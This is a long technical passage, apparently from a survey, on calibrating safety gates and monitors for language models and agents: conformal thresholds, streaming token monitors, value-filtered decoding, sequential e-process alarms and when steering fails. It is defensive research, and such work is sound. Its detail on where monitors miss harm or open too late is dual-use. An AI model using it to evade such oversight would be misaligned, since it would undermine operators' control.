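| 999 | 49 | 38 | 9 | 4 |

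With 99 examples, the threshold for a 5% budget has to move from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest. Tong and colleagues give the smallest calibration set that can work at all, the one for which zero openings is just enough:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, showing that a gate opens on at most 5% of safe inputs takes 59 safe examples, all of which must leave it shut. A 1% budget takes 299 examples and a 0.1% budget takes 2,995. An operator who wants room for error needs more, because a gate that meets the 1% budget can still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.5%, for instance, all 299 examples will leave it shut only about 22% of the time.

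The same arithmetic can check a threshold someone else has already set. In Lee and colleagues' test, Hermes 2 Pro with CAST refused 12 of 500 fresh Alpaca instructions, so with 95% confidence its refusal rate on such instructions is below about 3.9%. The test would have supported a 1% limit only if the model had refused at most one of the 500.

### Testing many settings

Bates and colleagues can search through thresholds without a further correction because the false intervention rate only falls as the threshold rises. If the budget instead limits the share of openings that are false, that share can rise or fall as the threshold moves. An operator may also want to choose a steering strength along with the threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles both cases by treating every candidate setting as a hypothesis to test.

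The operator tests the hypothesis that the setting's true error rate exceeds α by computing a p-value, which measures how surprising the calibration results would be if the hypothesis were true. If the p-value is small enough, the operator certifies the setting. Testing many settings makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the procedure has to limit the probability that *any* bad setting passes.

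The Bonferroni correction does this by testing each of N settings at level δ/N. It is simple but needs more data. With 100 thresholds and δ = 0.05, each test is run at level 0.0005, and certifying a 1% false intervention rate then takes 757 safe examples on which the gate never opens, instead of the 299 needed for a single threshold.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. Before looking at the calibration data, the operator chooses an order for the thresholds, usually from most cautious to most active, then tests each one at the full level δ. The search must stop at the first failure. It can therefore certify a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The operator can choose any order, but a poor one may stop the search before it reaches good thresholds.

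Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several budgets at once, and a setting must then pass the test for each. Once the procedure has certified a set of settings, the operator may choose among them by any criterion, even one computed from the same calibration data. A natural choice is the setting that catches the most harm. If no setting passes, the procedure returns none.

### The same method for missed interventions

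To limit missed interventions, the operator calibrates instead on harmful examples, which are inputs whose unmodified output is harmful. If the gate stays shut on j of m such examples, the chance that it stays shut on a new one is at most (j + 1)/(m + 1). The operator now chooses the *highest* threshold that keeps this fraction within the budget. With 99 harmful examples and a budget of 5%, the gate may miss up to four. The sample sizes for 95% confidence are also the same, so a 5% limit on misses requires at least 59 harmful examples with no miss.

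Harmful examples are harder to find than safe ones. Canesse and colleagues collected 50 harmful prompts that each of their models had answered. Even if a gate opened on all 50, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 5.8%. Collecting them takes even longer for a well-trained model, because a prompt it already refuses doesn't count as a harmful example here. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.5% of AdvBench prompts without steering, so an operator would need roughly 900 similar prompts to find 59 that it answers.

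Labelling errors also distort the threshold, usually making the gate too cautious about whichever error the budget limits. If a few harmful examples end up in the safe calibration set, their high scores push the threshold up. The gate then stays well within its false intervention budget but misses more harm. With 299 examples and a budget of 1%, a single mislabelled example with a very high score can do this, because no example's score is allowed to exceed the threshold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives an adjusted rule that uses a lower threshold when labels are unreliable. If the budget limits missed harm instead, safe examples mislabelled as harmful pull the threshold down and cause more false interventions.

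### When both budgets can't be met

An operator can calibrate one threshold on safe examples and another on harmful ones, but a gate that only acts or abstains can use only one. Whether a single threshold can meet both error budgets depends on how much the scores of safe and harmful examples overlap.

Tong and colleagues simulated scores for two classes by drawing from two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one class and 2 for the other. If the first class is safe and the second harmful, the error rates at different thresholds are as follows:

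| Threshold | Safe inputs that open the gate | Harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 36% | 5% |
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |

A threshold of at least 1.64 keeps false interventions to 5%, and a threshold of at most 0.36 keeps misses to 5%, so no threshold does both. Meeting both limits would require the centres to be 3.29 standard deviations apart instead of 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99 instead of 0.92. Despite its AUROC of 0.92, this gate misses more than a third of harmful inputs at a 5% false intervention rate.

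More calibration data helps only up to a point. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the gate will intervene on at most 5% of safe inputs. With 99 safe examples, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the gate typically misses about 55% of harmful inputs. With 999 examples, it misses about 41%. Perfect knowledge of the safe distribution would reduce this to 36%, and reducing it further within the same budget would require a better score.

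The gate can meet both budgets if it has a third action, which is to send an input to a reviewer. It acts on scores above 1.64, abstains on scores below 0.36 and sends everything in between to the reviewer. Under these curves, about 31% of safe inputs and 31% of harmful ones fall in that band. The two budgets then hold for the decisions the gate makes alone, but the reviewer's errors add to the total.

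### A gate with a feasibility test

Some operators care more about the share of openings that are mistakes than about the share of safe inputs that open the gate. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) describes a gate with a budget for the share of mistaken openings, though it doesn't involve language models. The gate determines from an input, before either model runs, whether a small decision tree can stand in for a random forest of 1,500 trees. An opening is a mistake if the tree's error exceeds the forest's by more than a set tolerance.

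They begin by asking whether any threshold could meet the budget. Let π be the share of inputs on which opening the gate is right, r the share of those on which it opens, and f the share of the other inputs on which it opens. At most a share α of openings can be mistakes only if

r/f ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα)

In one setting, the small tree was good enough on 16% of inputs and the error budget was 20%, so the gate had to be 21 times as likely to open on a suitable input as on an unsuitable one. The gate's AUROC was 0.70, but no threshold came close to that ratio, so the procedure routed nothing to the small tree. With a looser tolerance, the small tree was good enough on 82% of inputs and the required ratio fell to 0.88. The gate then routed 66% of inputs, even though its AUROC was only 0.59. The share of suitable inputs mattered more here than the quality of the score.

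This makes an error budget hard for safety gates to meet, because harmful outputs are usually rare. If one in a thousand outputs would be harmful and at most a fifth of interventions may be false, the required ratio is 3,996. The Beam probe caught 93.1% of harmful conversations with false alarms limited to 5% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 19. Even a budget that allowed nine false interventions in ten would require a ratio of 111. When harms are rare, an operator will usually have to limit the share of safe inputs that open the gate instead, and handle the false alarms through review.

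The calibration set also shrinks, because only the examples that open the gate count towards this budget. The operator needs at least 11 openings, all correct, to show with 90% confidence that at most 20% of openings are mistakes. If the gate opens on one request in a thousand, collecting them takes about 11,000 requests, although only the openings need labels.

Uddin and colleagues choose the threshold with the exact binomial bound at 90% confidence, but the way they search for it weakens the guarantee. Their algorithm starts at the lowest threshold, moves up and accepts the first one that passes, even if earlier ones failed. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires the search to stop at the first failure. Continuing past failures gives several bad thresholds a chance to pass by luck.

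The guarantee's 10% error allowance applies to the whole procedure, including the times when it returns no gate, so it doesn't promise that nine out of ten working gates are within budget. With a 10% budget, only 34 of the 210 combinations of 35 datasets and six tolerances produced a gate that routed anything. Seven of those 34 exceeded the budget on test data, which is 3% of all combinations but 21% of working gates. Some of the seven may be due to chance, since the test sets held about 300 inputs each. For budgets of 20% or more, Uddin and colleagues found that 7% to 12% of working gates exceeded the budget.

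Correcting the score's probabilities made little difference to the share of inputs routed. For one tolerance, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.184 to 0.060, but the share routed only fell from 44.6% to 42.1%. This fits the argument that only the order of the scores matters.

### When language-model outputs can be certified

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) examines how often this kind of calibration succeeds on language models. The system releases answers with high enough reliability scores and withholds the rest. Kotte calls withholding "abstaining", but it corresponds to a safety gate *acting*, since it changes what the user receives. The budget limits the average loss among released answers, with 90% confidence.

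An impossibility result comes first. Let μ be the average loss if the system released everything, M the largest possible loss and p the share of answers released. Released answers may have an average loss of at most α, and withheld ones can have an average loss of at most M, so

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

Rearranging gives the least that the system must withhold:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

A system's average loss and its error budget set a minimum share of answers it must withhold, and no score, bound or amount of calibration data can lower that minimum. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an average loss of 0.24 on a standard test of finding names in news text, so with a 10% budget it must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. The 3-billion-parameter version had a loss of 0.42 and must withhold at least 35.6%. Real systems have to withhold more, because reaching the minimum requires a score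 that identifies the worst answers perfectly.

The formula gives a quick check on how often a safety gate must act. If attackers send most of the traffic and 20% of unmodified outputs are harmful, the gate must act on at least 19% of inputs to keep harmful outputs to 1% of those released. If only one unmodified output in a thousand is harmful, the gate meets the same 1% budget without ever acting. A budget on released outputs is therefore nearly meaningless when harm is rare, and a limit on the share of harmful inputs missed is a better choice.

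Kotte then compared three confidence bounds. Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the losses vary. The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter when they vary little, but it adds a penalty that is large for small samples. The third bound is based on a betting game that starts with a stake of 1 and, for each calibration loss r, multiplies the stake by 1 + κ(α − r), where κ is the size of the bet. If the true average loss were α or more, the game would be fair or unfavourable, and the probability of the stake ever reaching 1/δ would be at most δ. The threshold is therefore certified if the stake reaches 1/δ.

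Suppose 300 released calibration answers all have a loss of zero. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality can then certify an error budget as low as 7.1%, Bernstein's 2.3% and the betting bound 1.5%. The exact binomial bound can certify 0.8%, but it works only when each loss is 0 or 1. Kotte compares only the first three, although the binomial bound suits a gate that counts errors.

The experiments used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and up to six scores. The table shows how many settings each bound could certify.

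| Budget | Settings | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four budgets from 5% to 20% | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| 30% | 179 | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| 40% | 179 | 57 | 48 | 55 |

Betting certified everything the other two did at strict budgets. Hoeffding did slightly better at loose budgets, because the settings that became certifiable had highly variable losses and Bernstein's extra penalty outweighed its advantage. Betting helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of the data for calibration, it certified 4.2% of settings, compared with 1.9% for Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding.

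Over five random splits of the data, only one of the 409 settings that betting certified exceeded its budget on the test set. But at strict budgets, even the best method failed to certify 89% of settings, and most of those it did certify were the ones that least needed it. Betting certified 72 of the 88 settings with low-variance losses, but only 8 of the other 628. Extracting fields into a fixed format, where the average loss was 3%, was easy to certify, while answering open questions, where the average loss reached 80% on one dataset, could not be certified at any strict budget.

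### What to do when no threshold passes

Kotte recommends computing the floor before calibrating anything, then choosing a bound and a score, and checking feasibility again whenever the data change. If the floor is higher than the operator can accept, the operator can only loosen the budget or use a better model. On the name-finding test, the 72-billion-parameter model could be certified at a 25% error budget and did not need to withhold anything at 30%.

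If the floor is acceptable but no threshold passes, the operator should compare the observed error rate with its upper bound. Suppose that, at the threshold needed to catch enough harm, the gate opens on none of 200 safe examples. The 95% upper bound is 1.5%, so the gate fails a 1% budget only because the set is 99 examples too small. If the gate instead opens on 20 of the 200, its true error rate is probably near 10%, and it needs a better score because more examples would only confirm that rate.

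Improving the score generally requires a new signal rather than a new combination of existing ones. Kotte found that the best score on seven of the eight datasets was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer. Combining the scores by logistic regression improved the ranking slightly but certified no settings beyond those that individual scores had already certified.

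If an operator tries an error budget of 1%, then loosens it to 2% and then 3% on the same examples until one succeeds, they have run three tests, but the stated confidence applies to only one. Using fresh calibration examples solves this, as does correcting for the number of budgets tried.

The system also needs a default for when no threshold passes calibration, and the safe default depends on the budget. If the budget limits false interventions, only a gate that never opens is sure to meet it, but that lets every harmful output through. If the budget limits missed interventions, only a gate that always opens is sure to meet it, which makes the model useless when the intervention is a refusal vector. An automated calibration script will use one of these defaults without warning unless its developer has programmed it to stop and report the failure.

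## Gates that are checked at every token or turn

Many gates decide at every token instead of once per input, because harm can begin in the middle of a reply. A small error rate per token can then become a large one per response. Suppose a gate wrongly opens on 0.1% of the tokens in safe responses, and that these mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it opens at least once in a 500-token response is

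1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If a gate makes mistakes independently on 0.1% of tokens, the chance of at least one mistake in a 2,000-token response is 86%. In practice, neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, so mistakes cluster and fewer responses contain one. At the same per-token rate, the share of 500-token responses with a mistake could be as low as 0.1%, if the gate is wrong on every token of those responses, or as high as 50%, if no response contains more than one mistake.

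Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem with probes applied to prompts. They set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on harmless coding requests padded with whole code repositories, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some of the probes score a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens, so a few stray tokens can push the prompt over the threshold.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
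|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tokens, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest tokens, trained as an attention probe | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The added code also differs from the short prompts in content, so length may not explain the whole rise. Averaging over all tokens removes the stray flags, but it dilutes a short attack so much that the probe almost never detects it. The ten-token window avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues used the probe with that window in their further experiments.

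### Rules of thumb against stray flags

Streaming monitors read a reply while the model is writing it, and their developers mostly use simple rules to handle stray flags. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). If mistakes on individual tokens were independent, this rule would cut the share of safe responses flagged from the 39% in the first example to 0.05%. But if half of all mistakes are followed by another, 22% of safe responses contain at least one, and the rule only lowers the share flagged to 12%.

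Requiring longer runs of flagged tokens removes more stray flags but makes the gate miss short harmful answers. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, point out that overall test scores hide this weakness because few test responses are that short. Their monitor therefore opens on a single token with a harm score of at least 0.975, or on two consecutive tokens that each score at least 0.70. *SentGuard* (2026) instead reduces the number of checks by judging completed sentences. A 500-token response might have 25 sentences, and at the same 0.1% error rate per check, the gate would wrongly open on 2.5% of such responses.

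An operator can't read the error rate per response off any of these rules. It has to come from measurements on whole responses.

### Calibrating on the lowest score in a response

Suppose lower scores mean more danger and the gate opens when a score falls below c. Then it opens at least once during a response exactly when the response's lowest score is below c. The operator can therefore represent each response by its lowest score and apply the rank rule to those scores from a set of safe responses.

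The proof only needs the responses to be exchangeable, so the tokens within a response may depend on each other in any way. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* also sets thresholds by the outcome for users. Its probes score every token, but it compares classifiers at thresholds that gave a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The lowest of many scores is usually well below a typical one, so a gate that checks many tokens needs a lower threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gate that checks one token can open at 1.64 standard deviations below the mean and stay within a 5% false-alarm budget. With 500 independent checks, the threshold has to drop to about 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, and the gate will miss more harm unless harmful tokens score that low.

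The calibration examples must also match the unit that the budget covers. A gate that wrongly opens on 5% of safe responses could interrupt 64% of 20-response safe conversations, if the mistakes are independent. An operator who wants a limit per conversation needs to calibrate on whole conversations, using the lowest score from each. For an agent, the unit is the whole run.

### Value-filtered decoding

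Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, built a gate of this kind that replaces individual tokens. Its score is a forecast called the value function:

V_t = P(the finished response is safe | the prompt and the first t tokens)

The forecast assumes that the unmodified model writes the rest. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The model draws one candidate for the next token in the usual way.
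2. A small network estimates the value of the response with that token added. If the value is at least c, the token stays and the gate remains shut.
3. If the value is below c, the gate opens. The model draws up to 39 more candidates, and the first one with a value of at least c takes the rejected token's place.
4. If all 40 candidates fail, the method uses the one with the highest value.

If the first candidate passes at every step, the response is exactly what the model would have written. When the gate opens, the filter removes the low-value tokens and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same. For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. With c = 0.3, the filter removes the first token, and the probabilities of the other two become 0.75 and 0.25.

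Controlled decoding, a competing method, multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV), where λ sets the strength. It has no equivalent of a shut gate, because it changes the probabilities even when every candidate is safe enough. Einbinder and colleagues report that controlled decoding and the two other steering methods they tested changed every response.

With the true value function, filtering can't make responses less safe on average, because it removes the candidates with the lowest chance of a safe ending. Filtering also keeps that chance at or above c, as long as the fallback in step 4 is never needed. This floor is weak when c is low, since at c = 0.3 the filter can accept a token after which the unmodified model would finish safely only 30% of the time.

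### A bound from Ville's inequality

The true value function also limits how often the gate opens on safe responses, however long they are. The proof uses a 1939 result about gambling by Jean Ville, recounted in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). If a gambler starts with 1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt, the chance of *ever* holding m or more is at most 1/m. A gambler who stops on reaching m still has an expected fortune of 1, which would be exceeded if the chance of reaching m were greater than 1/m. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that when m = 2, the odds of ever doubling one's money are no better than even. Kotte's betting bound uses the same inequality.

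Take a prompt to which the unmodified model gives a safe response with probability p. Einbinder and colleagues define

S_t = (1 − V_t)/V_t × p/(1 − p)

Before the first token, the value is p, so S_0 = 1. By Bayes' theorem, S_t is the probability of the tokens so far among unsafe responses, divided by their probability among safe ones. Among safe responses, S_t behaves like the gambler's fortune. Suppose the next token is "Sure" in 20% of safe responses and 60% of unsafe ones. Then S_t triples if the token is "Sure" and halves otherwise. Among safe responses, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair.

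The value drops below c exactly when S_t rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p). By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens in a safe response is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, S_t would have to exceed 21. The gate therefore wrongly opens on at most 1/21 of safe responses, or 4.8%.

Counting gives the same number and shows why the length of the response doesn't matter. Of the responses whose true value ever drops below 0.3, more than 70% end up unsafe. Only 10% of all responses are unsafe, so at most 14.3% of responses can ever drop that low. Safe responses that drop that low make up at most 4.3% of all responses, or 4.8% of all safe responses.

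The same count works for a mixture of prompts if p is the overall share of safe responses. If one response in a thousand would be harmful, a gate that uses the true value function could open as soon as the chance of harm passes 10% (c = 0.9) and still affect at most 0.9% of safe responses.

### When the value is only an estimate

In practice the value function has to be learned. Einbinder and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the model's activations, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. The network ranks responses well, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96 depending on the dataset and the part of the response. Its probabilities are less accurate, with an expected calibration error between 0.13 and 0.20.

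The counting argument fails for such an estimate, even if it is calibrated at each token, because a response whose *estimated* value drops below 0.3 may have a much better than 30% chance of ending safely. Suppose 90% of responses are safe, and an estimator gives a value of 0.2 to one token in a thousand and about 0.9 to the rest. If 20% of the low-scoring tokens come from safe responses, the estimator is perfectly calibrated token by token. But if the low scores occur independently, 10.5% of safe 500-token responses contain at least one, which is more than twice the bound of 4.8%. Unlike the true value function, this estimator ignores the earlier tokens in the response.

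Einbinder and colleagues restore a bound on how often the gate opens during safe responses by applying conformal risk control to the lowest estimated value in each one. They calibrated on 1,000 held-out responses per dataset and used only the safe ones, about 860 for HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people often ask for harmful content. With a 5% limit, the estimated value may fall below c in at most 42 of those 860. If the estimator is poor, c has to be lower and the gate catches less harm, but the bound still holds. The bound is an average over calibration sets. It covers only whether the gate opens, because the unmodified model didn't write the text after the first replaced token.

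### Safety gains at different budgets

The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Each point on the main trade-off curves is an average over 500 prompts. The false intervention rate stayed close to the chosen budget on all three datasets. The table gives results for HH-RLHF, apparently from Mistral 7B. Judging by the reported standard errors, the harmlessness scores are based on about 200 prompts.

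| False intervention budget | Responses left unchanged | Share judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 83.2% | 0.830 |
| 25% | 63.6% | 0.895 |
| 45% | 44.2% | 0.935 |
| 65% | 31.4% | 0.960 |
| 85% | 12.8% | 0.960 |

The rise from 0.84 to 0.935 required a budget that lets the gate open on 45% of safe responses. A 5% budget, which an operator might accept, produced no gain. The pattern was the same on BeaverTails, where 0.865 of responses were harmless at 5%, compared with 0.86 without filtering.

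The problem seems to be the token replacement rather than the gate. On HH-RLHF about 85% of responses were already safe, and at a 5% budget the gate leaves about 95% of those alone, which is 81% of all responses. Only 83% of all responses came through unchanged, so the gate must have opened on most of the harmful ones, but replacing tokens failed to make them safe. A likely reason is that the same c controls both the gate and the replacement. A tight budget forces c down, and the filter then accepts any token that keeps the response even slightly above a low threshold.

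An operator could use the calibrated c only for the gate, then apply a stricter filter or a refusal once the gate opens. This would not change the share of safe responses affected, which depends only on whether the gate ever opens, but each false intervention would do more damage.

Some false interventions also made safe responses unsafe, as in three of the six examples that Einbinder and colleagues print. In one, the model had declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but the filter replaced a word in the refusal and the model then began to describe the device.

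### Noise and a shared judge

As with Chow's rule, an error in the estimated value changes the decision only near the threshold. To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates at every step, with a standard deviation of up to twice the estimates' variation within a response. Value-filtered decoding scored higher on harmlessness than Controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings, three of which had no added noise. The exception was BeaverTails at the second-highest noise level, where Value-filtered decoding scored 0.890 and Controlled decoding scored 0.900.

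This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. The budgets in the test were 45%, 65% and 85%, so the filter was changing most responses, while Controlled decoding ran at the lowest of the five strengths used in the trade-off curves. The results also cover only harmlessness. Noise at every token lowers the minimum estimated value, so the gate will open on more safe responses unless the threshold is recalibrated, and opening on safe responses doesn't reduce the harmlessness score.

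Llama 3.1 8B supplied the safety labels for training the value network and also judged the final responses. If it labels a certain kind of harmful response as safe, the value network learns the same mistake and the evaluation counts those responses as safe. On a balanced sample of 280 responses, the judge's labels matched the researchers' on 256, or 91.4%, after the researchers had revised its instructions by hand to improve agreement. The 8.6% disagreement rate is nearly as large as the 9.5-point gain on HH-RLHF. An independent judge would make that gain more convincing, especially because Llama 3.1 8B was one of the three models being filtered.

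### Evidence that builds up during a run

A gate with a fixed threshold uses only the current score. Several mildly worrying scores can be stronger evidence than one bad score, and an e-process combines this evidence into a running number. If the run is safe, that number never exceeds the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes a series of fair bets. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that raises an alarm when the number reaches 1/α will interrupt at most a share α of safe runs. An alarm level of 20 therefore limits false alarms to at most 5% of safe runs.

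Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, applied this to agents that work in steps, such as tool calls. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step, and the method computes

M_t = (density of the scores so far among failed runs) / (density of the scores so far among successful runs)

Suppose a score of 0.6 is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and that scores at different steps are independent. Five such scores in a row give M_t = 2⁵ = 32, above the alarm level of 20. A gate with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would never have opened. If the densities are known exactly, no other e-process has a higher average logarithmic growth rate in failed runs.

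But the densities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio with a classifier for each step. The estimated ratio is no longer a fair bet, so the level 1/α loses its guarantee for the same reason that an estimated value function does. They fix this in a similar way, by recording the highest M_t in each of a set of successful runs and setting the alarm level from those values with the exact binomial bound.

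*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the exact version can also use an alarm level below 1/α if the number of checks has a known limit. An operator who caps an agent at 20 steps could use the lower level, but the guarantee may fail if the agent takes a 21st step.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematics and general questions. The results below are for a 40% budget on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

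| Monitor | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, alarm level from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated alarm level | 31% | 78% |

The second row uses a slightly less strict alarm level at the final step. The last row is the complete method, which caught more than twice as many failures as a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score.

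### One threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* and found that the more complicated method had little advantage. Their simple monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. They calibrated the threshold in two ways, one that keeps false alarms within budget on average and one that does so with high probability. They compared this monitor with Sadhuka and colleagues' method, run with both the level 1/α and the calibrated level.

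The first test used step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. A 7-billion-parameter verifier scored each step. Three of the four monitors stayed within their false alarm budgets, but the sequential test with the level 1/α exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on Mistral. That test caught the most wrong solutions at small budgets, but only because it exceeded them. The calibrated sequential test and the high-probability threshold caught about the same number.

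The fixed thresholds raised their alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the wrong solutions that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches only obvious mistakes will look fast. The sequential tests caught more wrong solutions overall, so some of their delay probably comes from harder cases.

Differences in the scores may explain why the two papers disagree about power, the share of bad runs that a monitor catches. On HotpotQA, the calibrated threshold stopped only 12% of successful runs with a budget of 40%. A calibrated threshold normally comes much closer to its budget, unless many runs tie for the lowest score. Ties are likely on HotpotQA because the verifier was a language model that wrote its probabilities as text, probably often as round numbers. Schirmer and colleagues used probabilities computed by the verifier,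 which rarely tie. But ties can't explain the whole disagreement, since Sadhuka and colleagues also found an advantage on mathematics with a verifier that computes its probabilities.

### The signal matters more than the test

In their second experiment, Schirmer and colleagues tried to detect harmful replies. On Anthropic's Red Teaming data, which contains conversations between a model and people trying to make it misbehave, the signal was Llama Guard's probability that the conversation so far was safe. Every monitor caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. On FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, the signal came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on FineHarm's own training set to detect harm token by token, and the monitors caught nearly all the harmful exchanges. The sequential test was best on the first dataset and the fixed thresholds were best on the second,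 but these differences were much smaller than the gap between the two signals.

They also tried a signal that needs almost no extra computation, the lowest probability that Mistral 7B gave to any token it wrote in a given step of a mathematics solution. At a false alarm budget of about 30%, monitors with this signal caught about half of the wrong solutions, while monitors with the separate verifier caught more than 90%. Random alarms would have caught 30%. An operator with time to improve only one part of such a monitor should therefore start with the signal, and a single calibrated threshold is a reasonable default for the rest.

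These experiments tested budgets from 5% to 50%. Few services could interrupt 5% of their safe conversations, but the comparison provides little evidence about budgets of 1% or less, where the threshold depends on the most extreme safe runs in the calibration set.

### Catching harm before the user reads it

Repeated checks make missed interventions less likely, since a gate misses a harmful response only if every score stays above the threshold. To limit misses, Schirmer and colleagues calibrated on the lowest score in each wrong solution and chose the lowest threshold that kept the share of undetected wrong solutions within a set limit. Misses stayed within that limit for both models, but Claude's correct solutions set off more false alarms than Mistral's. Perhaps Claude's few mistakes are harder to tell from correct reasoning, which would require a higher threshold.

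A gate that opens on the last token counts as a success by this measure, even if the user has already read the harmful part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper on its safety classifiers, checked for this by cutting each blocked reply at the token where the classifier would have stopped it and examining what the user would have seen. The system stopped the reply too late in 1.17% of attempted attacks.

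Researchers disagree about whether a gate can open too early on a harmful response. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and two existing monitors tended to open well before it. The paper treats this as premature and suggests that the monitors react to keywords. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which trains a monitor to forecast harm, counts an opening as on time if it comes by the end of the first harmful passage. A gate that reads a value function should open early, provided that its forecast is based on the response and that it stays shut on similar safe responses.

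Lenin and colleagues found that a monitor can appear to forecast well without using the response. In their first training set, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the monitor could do well using the prompt alone. When they tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Further training on 106,043 responses, including many that turn harmful partway through, helped raise its average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38% of its false positives.

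An operator can build the deadline into the calibration by marking where the harm begins in each harmful example and using the lowest score *before* that point. This requires a higher threshold, which causes more false interventions, and no threshold can help when a reply is harmful from its first word and the prompt contained no sign of it. Briefly delaying the text solves that problem. *SentGuard* releases each sentence only after the monitor has checked it, so the user waits slightly longer for every reply, including safe ones.

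## Testing whether the intervention helps

Steering an input that the gate has classified correctly may still change nothing or make the output worse, though most of the visible damage comes from steering misclassified inputs. The operator needs to know how steering would change the output, and the input's category is only a rough guide to that.

The cost rule p > F/(F + eM) assumes that acting prevents the harm with the same probability e on every input. If e varies, two inputs with the same probability of harm may need opposite decisions, so no threshold on p can be right for both. Where acting makes harm more likely, e is negative and the gate should block the intervention, however high the probe's estimate of p.

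A probe can reliably detect a problem that steering often fails to correct, as Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found for medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards in its replies. They then steered the model along the direction that separates the hazards it flagged from those it missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and broke 4 of the 65 correct detections. A gate based on a perfect hazard detector would have triggered steering on all 144 cases, and steering would have helped in 13% of them.

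At a tenth of that strength, steering corrected five errors and introduced five, while a random direction corrected seven. Even the 19 corrections may overstate the benefit, because Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same 144 cases. On Steerling-8B, a model with medical concepts that a user can edit directly, their best setting for the hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Editing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29.

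### Inputs on which steering works backwards

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at single inputs instead. They built vectors for 40 behaviours from multiple-choice questions, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question they measured

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

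where y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token. They applied the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to m. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour moves the model away from it, and they call such inputs anti-steerable. In several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, although the test questions came from the same source as the training questions.

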